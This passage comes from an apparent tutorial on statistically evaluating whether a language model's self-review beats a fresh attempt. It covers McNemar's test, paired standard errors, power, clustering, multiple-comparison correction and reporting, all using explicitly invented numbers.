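Comparing the review with a fresh attempt made at the same time avoids this assumption. Both gains start from the same first answers, which therefore cancel out:

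(review − first) − (fresh − first) = review − fresh

McNemar's test then compares the number of questions answered correctly only under review, here 130, with the number answered correctly only under the fresh attempt, here 97. The evaluator has to count these from the individual answers because they can't be calculated from the total scores.

| Comparison | Right only in the first set named | Right only in the second | Difference (points) | Statistic | p |
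|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review and first answer | 95 | 60 | +3.5 | 7.9 | 0.005 |
| Fresh attempt and first answer | 70 | 68 | +0.2 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Review and fresh attempt | 130 | 97 | +3.3 | 4.8 | 0.03 |

The last row is the main result, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the first row, partly because the fresh attempt adds its own noise.

The middle row is a check on the procedure. If the fresh attempt had scored much higher or lower than the first answer, the evaluator would need to look for a fault before interpreting the review. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model.

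The last row is needed because two gains can fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold without differing much from each other. The review's gain was significant and the fresh attempt's was not, but that alone doesn't show that the review worked.

The analysis should also account for the fact that both scores come from the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. The difference here is +1 on 130 questions, −1 on 97 and zero on the other 773. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 6.2 points. Treating the scores as if they came from different questions would give a standard error of 2.1 points and a p-value of 0.12.

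Of the 33 extra right answers, 25 come from repairing more wrong answers and 8 from damaging fewer right ones. The difference in damage is small enough to be due to chance, so the evaluator shouldn't claim that review protected right answers better than answering again did.

### Retest correlation and guessing

The fresh attempt also gives the retest correlation. Its flips average 69 in each direction, so the flip share F is 0.069. The average accuracy A of the two attempts is 0.621, and the retest formula gives

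r = 1 − F / (A(1 − A)) = 1 − 0.069 / 0.235 = 0.71

The model is fairly consistent, but answering again still repairs nearly a fifth of its errors.

Applying the guessing correction to the review instead gives

true learning = 4/3 × (9.5% − 28.5%/3) = 0

true forgetting = 4/3 × (6.0% − 28.5%/3) = −4.7%

Taken literally, the estimates mean that the model learned nothing and forgot a negative amount, which is impossible. Smith and Wagner attributed negative estimates in their data to statistical noise, but −4.7% is more than three standard errors below zero, so noise is unlikely to explain it.

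The correction also fails on the fresh attempt, where both estimates should be about zero but come out at −4.4% and −4.7%. The model must be repeating some of its wrong answers. These data don't fit independent blind guessing, so the evaluator should rely on the measured fresh attempt.

### The verdict

There is some evidence that the review improved answers by more than churn would. The estimated gain is 3.3 points, but the true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice that.

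The evaluator has no reason to pay for the review, because a vote at the same cost got 13 more answers right, though this doesn't prove that voting is better. Suppose 97 questions are right only under the vote and 84 only under the review. McNemar's statistic is then 0.9, and the review could plausibly be from 3.9 points worse than the vote to 1.3 points better. To claim that the two are equally good, the evaluator would have to set a margin in advance, such as two points either way, and show that the whole interval lies within it.

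The results also don't show that the content of the critiques caused the gain. A placebo critique would test this, but the test may need many more questions. If content accounts for half of the 3.3-point gain, and the real and placebo versions disagree as often as the review and fresh attempt did, detecting its effect would take about 6,500 questions.

### How many questions to use

The *power* of a study is its chance of finding a significant result if the effect is as large as assumed. Evaluators often aim for 80%. A formula by Connor, which *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses, gives the number of questions for a paired comparison:

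n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² / g²

Here, g is the assumed gain and d is the share of questions that only one of the two methods gets right. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With g = 0.033 and d = 0.227, the formula gives about 1,630 questions. With 1,000 questions, the study had about a 59% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

The share d is easy to underestimate. Two fresh attempts disagreed on 138 of the 1,000 questions. An evaluator who expected the same share for the review would have calculated that about 990 questions were needed and thought 1,000 enough. A small pilot that includes the review would give a better estimate. Evaluators who know only the likely accuracies can use Stata's *power pairedproportions*, which uses the two accuracies and the correlation between them.

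A repeat study should also be planned for a smaller gain, because significant effects in low-power studies tend to be overestimates. Detecting a gain of two points with the same share of disagreement would take nearly 4,500 questions.

### Answering each question several times

Running each question several times can partly make up for having too few questions. Miller separates the noise in a score into variation between questions and variation between a model's answers to the same question. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the second kind.

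Suppose the reviewed answers vary from run to run as much as the fresh attempts do. With 1,000 questions, the smallest gain detectable with 80% power would fall from 4.2 points with one run of each method to 3.0 with five runs and 2.8 with ten. Each run needs a new first answer and a new review of it. The evaluator should average the runs for each question before calculating the standard error, because repeated answers to the same question can't be counted as independent questions.

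The benefit of pairing and averaging can be larger. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, two models that each solve about half the tasks must score about 11 points apart for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Mirzaei warns that confidence intervals from a single run leave out the variation between runs. Under Miller's formulas, this is mostly not a problem when the model answers each question independently, because chance differences between answers already widen the spread across questions. But a single run misses anything that shifts all the answers together, such as the wording of the review prompt.

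Such omissions may be serious. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error in the invented evaluation were 40% too small, its true value would be 2.5 points, and the 3.3-point gain would not be significant.

The right interval also depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For a claim about these 1,000 questions alone, only the variation between answers matters, and the interval would be roughly 1.0 to 5.6 points. A claim about similar questions in general needs the wider interval of 0.4 to 6.2 points.

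### Questions that share a source

The calculations so far treat the questions as independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. If a review helps on one question in such a group, it will probably help on the others too, so the group carries less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

Miller found that allowing for this made standard errors 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test, and three times as large on DROP, another reading test. For groups of equal size, the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

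design effect = 1 + (questions per group − 1) × correlation within groups

Suppose the 1,000 questions had come from 250 passages with four questions each, and the differences between review and fresh attempt had a correlation of 0.1 within passages. The design effect would be 1.3. Dividing McNemar's statistic by this lowers it from 4.8 to 3.7 and raises p from 0.03 to 0.055, so even a weak correlation can move this result above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evaluator can account for the correlation by calculating clustered standard errors or repeatedly resampling whole passages.

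*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment on review comments for computer code, with 36 tasks and 13 repetitions of each. The original power calculation required 55 to 92 observations per comparison, but results from repetitions of the same task were so similar that design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. With a design effect of 12.4, 468 results carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. The researchers switched to the task as the unit of analysis and acknowledged that their planned power no longer applied.

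### Testing several prompts

An evaluator who tries several review prompts is more likely to get a lucky result. If five useless prompts are tested independently, at least one would appear significant about 23% of the time.

*Holm's procedure* corrects for this. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it is below that threshold, the evaluator compares the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than the number of tests, and so on until a p-value is too large. If the invented review had been the best of five prompts, its p-value of 0.03 would have been above the threshold of 0.01, so the result would not count as significant.

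The correction works only if it covers every comparison. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore includes all pairs of models by default, not just those a user might want to report. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, defines its groups of comparisons in advance and requires an effect size next to each p-value. For McNemar's test, the effect size is the ratio of the two counts, which is 130/97, or 1.34, for the invented review.

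If several review prompts share the same questions and fresh attempt, the evaluator can first test whether any of the scores differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired formulas to this case.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

In this invented evaluation, the evaluator could make the result look more impressive by reporting the comparison with the first answer, ignoring the vote or highlighting the repair rate. Choosing the main comparison before seeing the data removes that temptation.

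The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they develop or run a test, and to use a power calculation when judging whether a benchmark has enough questions. Evaluators may improve their prompts as they go, but should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

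For a self-correction test, a short plan written before the main run should cover:

- the main comparison, which will usually be review against a fresh attempt, and the smallest gain that would matter
- the number of questions and runs, with the assumed share of disagreement
- the final wording of both prompts, chosen on separate questions
- the treatment of unreadable answers, timeouts and tied votes
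- the unit of analysis if questions share a source.

### A reporting template

Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the number of groups if questions share sources, and the standard error beside each score. A self-correction study also needs the counts of changed answers and the results of its controls. The right-hand column gives the values for the invented evaluation.

| Report | Invented evaluation |
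|---|---|
| Questions and how the evaluator chose them | 1,000, not selected by difficulty |
| Independent sources | 1,000 |
| Guessing level | 25% |
| Runs per question | 1 |
| Unreadable answers: first, fresh, reviewed | 0, 0, 0 |
| First accuracy (standard error) | 62.0% (1.5) |
| Fresh attempt: repairs, damages, accuracy | 70, 68, 62.2% |
| Review: repairs, damages, accuracy | 95, 60, 65.5% |
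| Retest correlation | 0.71 |
| Repair rate: review, fresh attempt | 25.0%, 18.4% |
| Damage rate: review, fresh attempt | 9.7%, 11.0% |
| Review minus fresh attempt (95% interval) | +3.3 points (0.4 to 6.2) |
| Right only under review, only under fresh attempt | 130, 97 |
| Majority vote at equal cost | 66.8% |
| Review minus vote (95% interval) | −1.3 points (−3.9 to 1.3) |
| Placebo critique | Not run |
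| Review prompts tried on these questions | 1 |
| Main comparison fixed in advance | Yes, review against fresh attempt |

The evaluator should also publish the prompts, the model version, the settings and the result for every question, so that other researchers can rerun the paired tests or group the questions differently.

### Signs of a weak study

A reader can often spot problems without the full data:

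- The study reports accuracy before and after review but not the numbers of repairs and damages.
- The model reviewed only questions it had just failed, or the "hard" group comes from the same run as the first answers.
- First accuracy is below the guessing level or surprisingly low for the model, and there is no count of unreadable answers.
- Revision stops once the answer is right, or the prompt tells the model that it made a mistake.
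- The review uses several times as many tokens as the single answer it has to beat.
- The sample of "1,000 results" turns out to be 100 questions answered ten times.
- The researchers tried many review prompts but only one first prompt, and reported the best result on the same questions.
- The conclusion treats a non-significant difference as proof that two methods perform equally well.
- The main evidence is a handful of transcripts in which the model explains its mistake and corrects it.
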